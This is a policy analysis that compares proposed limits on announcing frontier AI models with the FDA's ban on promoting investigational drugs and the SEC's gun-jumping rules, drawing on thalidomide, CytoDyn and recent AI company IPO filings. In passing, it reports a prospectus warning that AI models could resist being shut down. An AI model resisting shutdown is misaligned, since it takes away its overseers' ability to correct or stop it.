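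Under the Commission's general guidance on product rules, offering a product before it is finished does not place it on the market. A company therefore probably would not place a model on the market by taking advance orders, publishing benchmark scores or promising a launch date while the model is still in training. A free waiting list for a finished system is harder to classify, because people sign up for the product but the company has not yet agreed to supply it.

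The EU AI Act comes close to banning companies from offering AI systems before safety conditions are met, at least for high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment. A company must check that such a system meets the Act's requirements before placing it on the market. But in most cases the company does this check itself, so an early offer would usually breach the Act only if the company had not finished its own assessment.

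### Compulsory review and the cost of delay

Gottheimer argues that review should be compulsory because officials should see powerful models before the public does, and a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee this. He accepts that private testing organisations are useful, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A company in a hurry can also decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, and under the present framework nobody has to tell the public that it did.

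The Fable 5 case adds to this argument because the government removed a model from the market overnight, even though it had no licensing power over AI models. A law that set out the tests, the evidence required and a right of appeal could restrain officials as well as companies. Anthropic wants such a law, although its own draft would require the government to meet a very high standard.

OpenAI objects that delay keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The suspension of Mythos 5 supports this, because Anthropic's partners were using that model for defensive security work and lost access to it for two weeks. A scheduled review would be less disruptive, since nobody would yet depend on the model. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and some customers had access throughout, so the delay was modest. A 60-day wait would hurt a developer more, especially if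 a competitor had already passed its review.

The length of the delay would depend on the reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a review requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are roughly five leading developers, it thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

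The American AI Security Act allows a model to be released once the review deadline passes, even if the review is unfinished. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency failed to act. If an announcement ban ended on the same day, the company could advertise a model that the government had not finished checking. With a required notice, customers would at least know that the NSA had not completed its review.

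Compulsory review would also weaken one of the main reasons for restricting announcements, because a company that had promised a launch date could not shorten a review of legally fixed length. The company could use the same 30 or 60 days to warn defenders, as OpenAI did with Astra, while the NSA examined the model. A ban on announcements would remove that warning period, and it would add little protection for the tests unless public pressure persuaded officials to finish early.

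## Drugs and medical devices: no promotion before approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether a medicine can go on sale, allows American drug companies to talk publicly about a drug that is still in trials but not to promote it. This is a natural starting point for a rule on AI announcements because it separates informing people about an unapproved product from promoting it.

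### What the rule forbids

Section 312.7 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to a drug trial's sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial), its investigators (the doctors who run it) and anyone acting for them, but not to journalists or unconnected scientists. According to the text in FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs*, the people it covers may not claim "in a promotional context" that the drug is safe or effective for the use under study, or otherwise promote it. They also may not distribute the drug commercially or test the market for it.

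The rule expressly protects the exchange of scientific information, including findings reported in newspapers and other lay media. A company can therefore announce that a drug exists, that a trial has begun and what the trial found. Since 2007, federal law has also required sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest phase in a public database. The drug rules give no basis for requiring full silence about a new AI system, because they make companies disclose some of the same kinds of facts that silence would hide.

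Related FDA regulations require the drug's package to carry a caution that federal law limits the drug to investigational use. A sponsor that wants to charge patients needs the agency's written permission and can recover only its direct costs. A sponsor also may not unduly prolong a trial once the results seem good enough to support an application for approval. The FDA introduced the current version of these rules in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), where it reasoned that people should not take an experimental drug for longer than the research requires.

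The drug rule most resembles the ban on offers and safety claims, one of the four restrictions on AI announcements compared earlier. The drug rule is stricter in that it also bars promotional claims that the product works. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview as research, but could not have used them to attract paying customers. It would also have needed permission to charge its partners, and could not have made a profit from them.

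The FDA has good reason to distrust early claims of success. It estimated in 1987 that about 80% of early investigations never led to an application to sell the drug. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* quotes William Thomas Beaver's view that controlled trials separate the few true advances from "a legion of false leads". A company that promotes a drug before those trials will usually promote one that never reaches patients.

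### Thalidomide and the doctors' samples

The best-known abuse of investigational drugs in the United States involved thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States.

At the time, the law gave Merrell two advantages. Companies could freely distribute a drug to qualified investigators if they labelled it investigational, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. And a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within sixty days. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that the agency had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs. The review deadline in the American AI Security Act would create a similar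 risk.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She found that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Each time the sixty days ran out, she told Merrell that its evidence was incomplete, which stopped the automatic approval. Merrell had hoped to sell the drug in time for Christmas 1960, when sedatives sold best, and its staff visited and telephoned her and complained to her superiors.

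Merrell had meanwhile given more than 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Some of these doctors were running real studies, but far more received thalidomide in "the drive to publicize the drug", as Kelsey writes in her *Autobiographical Reflections*, published by the FDA. Merrell told the larger group that the drug was about to reach the market and that they need not bother much with records. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, published by a survivors' group, quotes an internal FDA memo from October 1962 that called the programme a "sample promotion scheme".

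The missing records did the most harm after the danger emerged. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told Kelsey that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. In December Merrell warned the 37 American doctors named in its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Kelsey assumed that these were all the doctors who had the drug. In February 1962 Time gave the drug's American brand name and reported the danger, but most Americans didn't hear about it until July, when the Washington Post ran a front-page story about Kelsey.

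A false impression about where the drug was on sale also delayed the discovery. Kelsey recalls that a German researcher, H. Weicker, asked American hospitals whether they had seen similar birth defects. Only one centre, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, had. Weicker believed that thalidomide was already on the American market, so he took the small number of cases as a sign that the drug could not be the cause. Kelsey says that a letter the German manufacturer sent out gave this impression. Accurate public information about who was taking the drug would have helped Weicker.

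The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States. The survivors' group points out that only nine of the mothers had received American samples, while the others got the drug abroad or from relatives who travelled. It also argues that the true number was higher, which is plausible because many doctors kept no records.

This history supports controls on distribution more strongly than controls on announcements. Kelsey protected most Americans by refusing to let the drug go on sale. The harm that occurred came from tablets Merrell's salesmen gave to doctors in private, and a ban on public statements would have done little to stop this. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that supplied a model to thousands of customers, called this a research preview and kept no record of what went wrong.

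### The reforms of 1962

Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. Sponsors now had to send the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to sign agreements to keep records. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

Senator Estes Kefauver was concerned about high drug prices and extravagant advertising claims when his hearings began in 1959, before he knew about thalidomide, according to FDA historian John Swann. Thalidomide gave his stalled bill the public support it needed to pass. In June 1963 the FDA announced regulations on the manufacture, effectiveness and promotion of drugs to carry out the new law.

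The Cato Institute (2024) objects to the usual account of these reforms because the FDA had already been responsible for drug safety for more than two decades, and the main changes concerned effectiveness, which was not the problem with thalidomide. This criticism is fair when applied to the new approval standard, but less so for the new controls on trials, which dealt directly with how Merrell had distributed its samples.

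Tantibanchachai, by contrast, writes that the amendments required the FDA to approve a drug before the company could publicize it. The present rule is much narrower, since it allows a company to publicize its trial results. The thalidomide disaster helps explain why regulators distrust promotion disguised as research, but it is harder to show that it prompted the ban on promotional claims.

### Six statements about one trial

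Suppose a company is testing a drug to prevent migraine. The table applies the rule to six things the company might say before approval. The drug and the figures are invented.

| Statement | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We have started a trial in 400 people with migraine." | Yes | It reports a fact and makes no claim about the drug's effects. |
| In a journal and to a newspaper: "Patients on the drug had three fewer headache days a month, and those on placebo had two fewer. One in ten on the drug felt sick." | Yes | It gives the result, the comparison and the side effect, and leaves the conclusion open. |
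| "We have applied for approval, and the FDA aims to decide by 14 March." | Probably | A date is not a claim that the drug works, though it could form part of a sales pitch. |
| On the company's website: "Our drug safely prevents migraine." | No | It claims that the drug is both safe and effective. |
| In an interview the company paid for: "The trial missed its main goal, but the results in younger women were really strong." | No | It uses a selected result to suggest that the drug works. |
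| "Order now for delivery on the day of approval." | No | It starts selling the drug before approval. |

The second and fifth statements both report results to the public. They differ in what the company leaves out, what it concludes and whether it paid to reach its audience. The medium alone does not determine whether a statement is allowed. The rule protects the reporting of findings in lay media, but in 2010 the FDA sent a letter about an investigator's interviews with journalists.

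The third statement is the most relevant to AI launches. Drug companies commonly tell investors when they expect a decision, so the drug rule gives little support to a ban on announcing dates. But an AI developer that runs its own tests can shorten them to meet an announced date, while a drug company has no such control over the FDA's review.

### The chief executive's interview

In September 2021 Nader Pourhassan, then chief executive of the small drug company CytoDyn, gave a video interview about leronlimab, a drug the company was testing against COVID-19. CytoDyn linked to the video on its website. In February 2022 the FDA sent the company a warning letter (*CytoDyn, Inc*, 2022).

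Pourhassan called the results in critically ill patients "really strong". He said 78% of these patients had survived after one dose and 82% after another, and invited viewers to imagine the figure rising to 88% and then 95%. He admitted he was "making up numbers", but added that if the pattern continued, these would be the most fantastic results anyone could have imagined.

The trial had failed. Among its 394 patients, 20.5% of those given leronlimab died within 28 days, compared with 21.6% of those given a placebo. The drug also missed every secondary goal set in advance. About 78% of the placebo group therefore survived. That group included people who were less ill than the ones Pourhassan was describing, so the two survival rates are not directly comparable, but the placebo result shows that a 78% survival rate means little without a comparison.

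A company can also easily find a favourable result in one group of patients by chance. If it tests a drug that does nothing in ten independent groups, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In May 2021 the FDA publicly criticised CytoDyn for promoting an analysis of only 62 patients. None of CytoDyn's results for separate patient groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

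The FDA rarely comments on drugs in development because it has to protect commercial secrets, but it made an exception with its May statement because it thought the public interest was greater (Mezher, 2022, *OPDP’s first warning letter of 2022 targets CytoDyn for COVID claims*). This confidentiality can leave the public with only the company's account of a product. Classified tests of AI models can have the same effect.

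The FDA also had to show that the interview was promotion and not journalism. Koblitz, Levy and Wasserstein (2022), in *Fake News?*, point to a footnote in the letter where the FDA noted that the publisher, Proactive, takes payment from the companies it covers. Proactive's terms set the fee at $25,000 a year. CytoDyn had listed the paid interview under "In the News", but that did not make it independent reporting.

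The legal basis was indirect, resting on a labelling rule. A drug must normally carry directions that an ordinary person could follow safely, which is impossible for one that needs a doctor's supervision. Drugs under study are exempt only if the sponsor obeys the rules for investigational drugs, including the ban on promotion. CytoDyn lost the exemption by promoting leronlimab, which made the drug legally "misbranded", and supplying a misbranded drug is an offence.

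Congress could not simply copy this method for AI. The FDA can attach conditions to a drug company's speech because the company already needs an exemption to supply its drug for trials. An American AI developer needs no such exemption to train a model or let testers use it.

The FDA gave CytoDyn 15 working days to respond and asked it to correct the claims, where possible in the same media and for about as long as the originals had run. The company had dismissed Pourhassan in January, before the letter arrived. In April 2023 the agency found that the company appeared to have addressed the violations and closed the case (FDA, *CytoDyn, Inc*, 2023).

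### How often the FDA acts

The FDA rarely sends letters about promoting unapproved drugs. The blog Eye on FDA counted 309 letters from the agency's drug promotion office between 2004 and 2016, of which nine concerned investigational drugs. One of the nine was a warning letter, and the others were milder. All nine went to small companies, and seven concerned websites. In these letters, the FDA relied on the overall impression created by several statements, not on a single sentence.

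The law firm AGG, in *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, thinks the CytoDyn letter resulted from an unusual combination of problems, including a pandemic, an earlier public rebuke and very definite claims. The office was sending few warning letters of any kind at the time. A later one to AstraZeneca was only its seventh since March 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *CytoDyn’s Promotion Of Investigational Drug Leronlimab Once Again Rebuked By US FDA*. These counts may no longer describe how often the agency acts, because in September 2025 the FDA announced a much broader campaign against misleading drug advertising, though mainly for drugs already on sale.

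The FDA may have sent few letters because most companies obey the rule or because it seldom catches those that don't. Large companies employ lawyers to review their publicity, which may explain why the count includes only small ones. The leading AI developers could afford such reviews too, so a similar rule might change their behaviour even if a regulator rarely enforced it.

### Insurers and investors

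Health insurers set their budgets before they know which new drugs will reach the market. In December 2022 Congress passed the Pre-approval Information Exchange Act, which lets drug and device makers share certain information about products they are still seeking approval for with insurers and the committees that choose which drugs to cover. This can include trial results, the expected price and the likely date of approval.

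The company must make clear that the product is unapproved and describe its stage of development. It must not present only favourable results or conclude that the product is safe or effective. If the information becomes seriously out of date, the company must update it.

Congress allowed companies to share dates and prices with a specialist audience with a practical reason to know them. An AI law could make a similar exception for organisations that need to prepare for a new model, such as hospitals defending their networks.

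The drug rule has no express exception for statements to investors, though separate laws require listed companies to disclose certain facts to them. A factual report of a trial result does not usually conflict with the rule. Proactive presents itself as a service connecting companies with investors, but that did not protect CytoDyn. An exception for AI developers would similarly need to cover the disclosures the law requires without covering every interview on an investment website.

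### Medical devices

Section 812.7 sets a similar rule for medical devices under study. As given in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*, it bars the sponsor and investigators from promoting or test-marketing a device before approval, and from claiming that it is safe or effective. The limit on prices is looser than for drugs, because the sponsor and investigators can charge enough to recover the costs of research and development as well as manufacturing. Unlike the drug rule, section 812.7 does not expressly protect scientific exchange.

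Many devices reach the market by an easier route, 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. Under a long-standing FDA policy, the company may advertise and display the device while its application is pending, but may not take orders, or be prepared to take orders, that could lead to sales. The stricter rule can still apply if the device is in a clinical study.

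The FDA can be less strict here because doctors already know a similar product. The ban on orders also leaves customers free to buy something else if clearance is late or never comes. A trade-show visitor loses nothing by seeing an uncleared scanner, but a hospital that has signed a contract for one has a reason to want it cleared quickly.

A rule for AI could distinguish between models in the same way. A developer could advertise a modest update during review, but would face tighter limits on advertising a model with new dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to decide which models counted as updates, and the name would be a poor guide. GPT-6.1 Astra sounded like a modest update, but OpenAI shelved it because of its behaviour in testing.

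### The European ban on advertising

In the European Union, Article 87 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires member states to prohibit any advertising of a medicine that has no marketing authorisation. The directive defines advertising as information, canvassing or inducements designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or use of medicines. A company can therefore publish trial results in a scientific journal, as long as it is not doing so to promote the drug.

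The European ban can apply to people whom the American rule does not cover. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Frede Damgaard, a Danish journalist who had described the benefits of a rosehip powder on his website when the powder was not authorised in Denmark. The court held that information from a third party could count as advertising even if the third party acted independently of the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI might restrict bloggers and reviewers who praise an unreleased model, as well as its developer.

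The EU has been revising its medicines law. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a replacement directive kept the ban on advertising unauthorised medicines. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the wider reform in December 2025.

### Evidence that the rule protects patients

No study seems to isolate the effect of the promotion rule on patients' health. Such a study would be difficult because Congress and the FDA changed so much else in the early 1960s. Tantibanchachai reports that average annual approvals of new drugs fell from 46.2 before the amendments to 15.7 in the following decade. Critics blamed the amendments for holding back useful drugs, but their complaint was about the burden of proving effectiveness, so it isn't evidence about the ban on promotion.

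The case for the rule therefore rests on reasoning and examples. A seriously ill person who hears that an experimental drug works may join a trial with false hopes, press a doctor for access or put off a proven treatment. A doctor who believes a drug is already proven may record side effects less carefully, as Merrell encouraged its doctors to do.

CytoDyn's case shows the limits of enforcement. Pourhassan repeated his claims four months after the FDA publicly contradicted them. By then, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, had also demanded documents from the company. The warning letter arrived nearly five months after the interview. During that time, most patients were protected because they could not buy the drug.

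The drug rule also addresses different dangers from those that worry critics of AI announcements. It protects people from believing false or unproven claims, but it does nothing to slow a race between companies, since rivals can read each other's trial results and see the public register of trials. Applied to AI, it would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing the accurate benchmark scores for Astra that might have made competitors hurry.

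### Trials, approval and AI models

The drug rule depends on knowing what a product is for. A sponsor may not claim that a drug works "for the purposes for which it is under investigation", such as preventing migraine. A frontier model has thousands of possible uses, and its developer may not know the most important ones at launch. A regulator could instead apply the rule to claims about particular risks, such as a claim that a model will refuse to help with cyberattacks.

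The FDA can also check claims about a drug against a defined trial. CytoDyn had to state its trial's main goal in advance, so the agency could show that Pourhassan was relying on a secondary analysis of a failed trial. AI developers usually choose which benchmarks to publish after seeing the scores. A regulator would find it hard to prove that they had published only the flattering scores unless they had to name the tests beforehand and report every result.

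Some claims about AI models are easier to check than claims about drugs. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can repeat a benchmark within days, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3, while a new drug trial can take years. A premature claim about a model's ability is therefore less dangerous than one about a drug. A claim that a model is safe is harder to check, because a few days of testing may miss a rare failure or a new way around its safeguards.

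The restriction on promoting a drug ends when the FDA approves the drug. A company therefore knows when it can start advertising, and the public can see whether the FDA has made a decision. Most AI laws and bills have no equivalent approval step.

An AI regulator would also have to work faster than the FDA did. OpenAI began releasing Astra ten weeks after it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. A correction that took as long as the FDA's letter to CytoDyn would have arrived after customers had moved on to the next model.

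## Share offerings: no offers before registration

A company preparing its first sale of shares to the public must be more careful about what it says than a drug company running a trial. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids it to offer shares before it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the company's business, finances and risks. Lawyers call an offer made before filing "gun-jumping".

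The rule originally let companies say almost nothing about a share offering before registering it. Over the past two decades the SEC has increasingly let them speak, often on condition that they file what they say and accept liability for it. AI developers now have direct experience of these rules, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and OpenAI has submitted a draft registration statement.

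### What counts as an offer

Section 5(c) of the Act bans offers before filing, and the SEC interprets "offer" very broadly. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Loose Lips Sink Ships (and IPOs)*, a guide for companies planning an initial public offering (IPO), warns that optimistic remarks about how fast a company or its industry is growing can count as offers. Even saying "we expect to continue to grow" is risky. The SEC is concerned that such remarks "condition the market", making investors enthusiastic before they can read the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for buyers.

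A company can break the rule against offers before registration without mentioning its shares, whereas a drug company breaks the promotion rule by making claims about its drug. This breadth makes the share-offering rule hard to evade but also hard to follow. Hamilton & Associates Law Group advises companies to have lawyers clear press releases, interviews and conference appearances in advance, even those expected to be harmless. An equally broad definition of announcing an AI model could cover a chief executive's remark that next year will be exciting.

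### The three periods

The law divides an offering into three periods, with different limits in each.

| Period | Offers | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | None, spoken or written, unless an exception applies | None |
| Waiting, from filing until the SEC declares the registration effective | Spoken offers, and written ones that use a prospectus meeting the legal requirements | No binding sales, though investors can say how much they would buy and at what price |
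| After effectiveness | Allowed, with a prospectus | Allowed, with a final prospectus |

The first period starts when the company and its underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares, agree to go ahead, according to Securities Law Blog's *Corporate Communications During the Public Offering Process; Avoid Gun Jumping*. The company can still issue a short notice under Rule 135, which may give the company's name, the basic terms of the shares, the expected timing and the purpose of the sale, but may not name the underwriters.

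During the waiting period, managers usually spend two or three weeks on a "road show", presenting the company to large investors. They have to be careful about the medium, because a live webcast counts as speech, but a recording that people can play later counts as writing, as do most emails and social media posts. Under Rule 134 the company can also publish somewhat fuller details, such as the price, the underwriters and the road show dates.

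Hamilton & Associates Law Group says the restrictions last until 25 days after the offering date, so some caution is still needed after the sale.

A drug company must wait for approval before it promotes a drug, but a company selling shares can start its sales pitch while the SEC is still reviewing its registration statement. The statement is already public by then, so investors can check the pitch against it. A similar AI rule would let a developer promote a model once it had published a full system card, even if an outside body had not yet cleared the model. The developer would have to publish its bad test results before it advertised, but it could still promote a model that later failed the review.

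Securities law gives little support to a ban on naming dates. Rules 134 and 135 both let a company say when it expects to sell its shares. A public date is less likely to hurry the reviewers here, because the company cannot complete a sale until the SEC declares the registration effective.

### Google's interview with Playboy

In 2004, while Google was preparing its IPO, Playboy published an interview with founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page. They spoke pleasantly and fairly generally about the company, saying, for example, that "people use Google because they trust us". They did not mention the offering or the shares.

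According to Securities Law Blog, the SEC required Google to amend the prospectus by adding a warning that the interview might have violated section 5, including the full text of the article, and addressing differences between the article's statistics and its own. The blog says the SEC "determined" that the interview was gun-jumping, but the warning it describes was more tentative. The outcome may therefore have been closer to a negotiated correction than to a finding that Google had broken the law.

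A company is strictly liable for false statements in its prospectus, meaning that a buyer need not prove it meant to deceive anyone. Putting the magazine interview in the prospectus therefore made Google liable for any false figure the founders had given. It also let readers see the founders' remarks next to the company's audited accounts and its list of risks.

A regulator could do something similar with AI. If a developer praised a model's safeguards too early, the regulator could require the developer to reprint the claim in the system card, beside the test results, and correct the claim wherever the two differ. The public would lose no information. But this would do nothing about a rival who had already read the claim and sped up, or an attacker who had learned that a certain kind of attack was possible.

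### Delay, refunds and liability

The SEC's harsher options include administrative penalties and a "cooling-off" period, which delays the offering until the effect of the publicity fades. The delay may force a company that timed its offering carefully to sell into a worse market. A company can violate section 5 even if it didn't mean to.

Buyers may get a right of rescission, which lets them return the shares and recover their money. If someone paid $100 for a share now worth $60, rescission shifts the $40 loss to the company. In a large offering, one careless interview could in theory cost the company billions of dollars, which is why lawyers worry about interviews.

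Rescission would not work well for AI. A customer who subscribes to a chatbot after an early announcement has lost little, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers at all. A cooling-off period would work better. A developer that announced a model too early could have to wait an extra month before releasing it, which would cancel much of the commercial benefit of announcing early. But the SEC can delay a share sale because the sale cannot go ahead without the agency's clearance, and no American agency has a general power of that kind over AI releases.

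### How the SEC loosened the rule

The SEC made its largest changes in 2005, including Rule 163A, which generally protects what a company says more than 30 days before it publicly files its registration statement. The protection applies only if the company doesn't mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the statement from circulating during the 30 days before filing. A magazine interview given before that period can still lose this protection if the magazine publishes it during those 30 days.

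Rule 169 protects factual business information that a company regularly releases, including advertisements for its products. A company has to meet several conditions:

- It has released this kind of information before, in the ordinary course of business.
- The timing, manner and form match its past practice.
- The information is for customers, suppliers or others who are not being addressed as investors.
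- The employees who usually release such information do so.
- The statement makes no predictions and does not mention the offering.

The 2005 reform also allowed the "free writing prospectus", which is any written sales material other than the prospectus. The company usually has to file it with the SEC and is liable for its contents. Bracewell's *Easing the Prohibitions Against Gun-Jumping* explains that the largest established issuers can make offers before they file a registration statement, but must generally mark their written offers with a legend and file them.

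In 2012 the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act let smaller companies "test the waters" by asking large professional investors, before or after filing, whether they would be interested in an offering. At first this applied to companies with annual revenue below $1 billion. In February 2019 the SEC proposed extending it to every issuer, and the extension took effect that December. According to Bracewell, the aim was to give companies a cheap way to measure demand before paying for an offering.

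On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed giving many more companies the freedoms of the largest issuers. Companies would have to be listed on a national exchange to qualify, so the change would probably help Anthropic sell more shares but not help OpenAI with its first sale. Comments closed on 27 July, and The National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* says it is uncertain whether or when the SEC will adopt the proposal. A week after the proposal, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would also welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules themselves, which are more than 20 years old. His reason, quoted in Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026), is that businesses now communicate very differently with employees, customers and investors.

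### Why silence gave way

Silence during an offering has drawbacks for the investors it is meant to protect. The company still has to sell products, hire people and answer customers, and investors learn about it from those activities. A ban that covered all of this would leave investors knowing less. Filing is a safeguard with fewer drawbacks, since the public gets the information and misled buyers can sue.

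Technology has also made silence harder to maintain, because a rule written for letters and newspapers now applies to websites, recorded video and employees' personal accounts. Hamilton & Associates Law Group recommends that companies forbid staff from posting any company information online during an offering. That would be strange to ask of AI researchers who regularly discuss their work on social media.

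Some of the loosening did not make companies more accountable to the public. When a company tests the waters, it speaks privately to large investors and does not have to file what it tells them, although the laws against fraud still apply and the SEC may ask for copies. In theory, an institution with $100 million of securities can protect itself. Small investors may still be at a disadvantage because they don't hear what the company says. The 2012 law also let banks, including those selling the shares, publish research on the smaller companies during an IPO, so a bank's analysts could praise a company while the company itself stayed quiet.

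Critics of the SEC's current programme argue that weaker disclosure will damage investors' confidence without bringing many more companies to the market. Atkins's main argument for reform is that the United States has far fewer public companies than in the 1990s. Neither argument applies directly to AI announcements, since a lawmaker who wants to slow a race between developers would not want to encourage more launches.

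The strongest reason to copy the SEC's approach for AI is that it depends on verifiable facts. It works because a prospectus contains audited accounts and courts can decide whether a statement about revenue was false. But filing a developer's claim that its model is "well aligned" would achieve less, because there is no agreed way to audit that claim.

### Anthropic's launches before its share sale

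Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. In the notice, the company cited Rule 135 and added almost nothing except that the number of shares and the price were not yet set and that the offering would depend on market conditions. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic continued to launch models throughout. The table compares some of its statements with those dates. Only the notice of 1 June cites a rule. The other entries in the last column are inferences, and a lawyer might argue that an ordinary product launch is not an offer of shares.

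| Date in 2026 | Statement | Timing | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview | 202 days before the public filing | Rule 163A |
| 1 June | It says it has submitted a draft | 147 days before | Rule 135 |
| 9 June | It launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 139 days before | Rule 163A |
| 28 September | It launches Sonnet 5.5 | 28 days before | Rule 169 |
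| 30 November | Amodei says that pre-training of the next model has moved to January | 11 days after trading began | Perhaps Rule 168, a version of Rule 169 for companies that already report to the SEC |

The first row is relevant to the accusation that Anthropic published its claims about Mythos to build excitement before selling shares. Even if that was the motive, the gun-jumping rules would probably not have prevented the announcement. It came more than six months before the public filing, which is the one that counts for the 30-day rule. Techzine's *Claude's creator Anthropic overtakes OpenAI at the IPO game* notes that the company was still holding back a broader release of Mythos when it submitted its confidential draft, so investors spent those weeks hearing about a model that most people could not use.

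Sonnet 5.5 came out two days inside the 30-day window. Rule 169 fits a launch like this well because Anthropic releases models often and announces them to customers in much the same way each time. The rule would protect a description of the model and its price, but not a prediction that it would double the company's revenue.

However, past practice is an awkward standard for AI. It lets a developer that has always published long, excited launch posts publish another, and it gives a new company with no history of announcements nothing to follow. It also fits unusual models badly. Anthropic had never before withheld a model as it withheld Mythos Preview, so its announcement of the model could hardly match earlier ones, even though it contained the warning that defenders most needed.

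Amodei's statement of 30 November fell within the 25 days after the offering. It concerned a plan, which Rule 169 does not cover. Once a company reports regularly to the SEC, Rule 168 can also protect some forward-looking statements. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay to buyers.

### OpenAI's notice

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), published on 8 June, also cited Rule 135 but was more conversational. (An S-1 is the usual form for a registration statement.) OpenAI wrote, "We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it." It added that it had not decided on timing, partly because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. That remark goes a little beyond the facts the rule lists, though it helps explain the timing.

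On the same day, Sam Altman published what InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) calls an expansive vision of where AI is heading and what OpenAI expects to do with any capital it raises. This looks more like conditioning the market than any model launch does, because investors care a lot about how a company will spend their money. Rule 163A might still protect it, since OpenAI can wait at least 30 days before filing publicly, but only if the text does not refer to the offering, and a passage about raising capital comes close to doing so.

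OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 18 days after its notice and later announced Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company said noticeably less about its products while preparing to sell shares. The rules are meant to protect people who might buy the shares, not to keep companies quiet about their products, and any protection for customers and the wider public comes from other laws.

The two companies' experience also suggests that full silence is hard to maintain for long. OpenAI expected news of its filing to leak. Anthropic's draft did leak, and Reuters published many details weeks before the public filing. The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to prevent leaks by telling some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the deal. The banks found a way around this limit. Most of the banks received documents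 through a platform that recorded which pages each banker viewed and displayed the banker's name across them.

Bankers complained that late information and rushed approvals made their work harder. One draft sent to them had the wrong price range and share information, and the correction arrived at about 2 a.m. These complaints are anonymous and come from people who shared more than half a billion dollars in fees. But they suggest how secrecy could affect outside safety testers, who would also have to check a company's work with limited access and little time.

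### When investors have to be told

A registration statement must disclose the company's risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's filing was 335 pages long, nearly a third of it on risks. Anthropic warned that models could resist being shut down, and that new ones might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them and build safeguards. Companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, since leaving one out can lead to lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely the dangers are. Still, Anthropic publicly admitted that testing might not keep up, in a document for which it is legally liable.

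The SEC's staff can press companies to disclose more. In Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*, Atkins said he had not seen a warning about existential risks in a prospectus before, and that his staff ask questions to get the disclosures investors need. A law requiring full silence about uncleared models would conflict with the SEC's questioning, because the SEC might ask which upcoming products a company's forecasts depended on, and the AI regulator would forbid the company to answer in public.

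The conflict would continue after the IPO, because a listed company has to keep its investors informed. Suppose a developer has forecast revenue of $90 billion for next year, a third of it from a model that it is not allowed to mention. The model then fails a safety test. Until the developer corrects its forecast, people who buy the shares are paying for $30 billion of revenue that may never arrive. Employees and outside testers know about the failure and may be tempted to sell. The developer could lower the forecast without giving a reason, but investors would guess at the reason, some of them wrongly.

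Such a conflict arose within securities law itself in 2018, after a company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Two of its shareholders, Elbit Imaging and Clal Biotechnology Industries, issued press releases about the submission, and SEC staff asked the company why this was not gun-jumping. In its reply, reproduced on JD Supra, the company said it had advised both shareholders against the releases. Their lawyers had answered that Israeli law required the releases, because the shareholders were listed in Tel Aviv and had to give their own investors accurate information.

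The company also argued that the releases stayed within Rule 135. The staff appear to have asked nothing further. The shareholders could satisfy both duties by using the short notice that rule allowed to report a planned offering without promoting it.

Publicly traded companies have also invested in AI developers, including Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. An announcement ban that applied only to developers would leave these companies free to tell their own investors about an unannounced model. Extending the ban to them could force them to choose between obeying it and meeting their disclosure duties, possibly in several countries.

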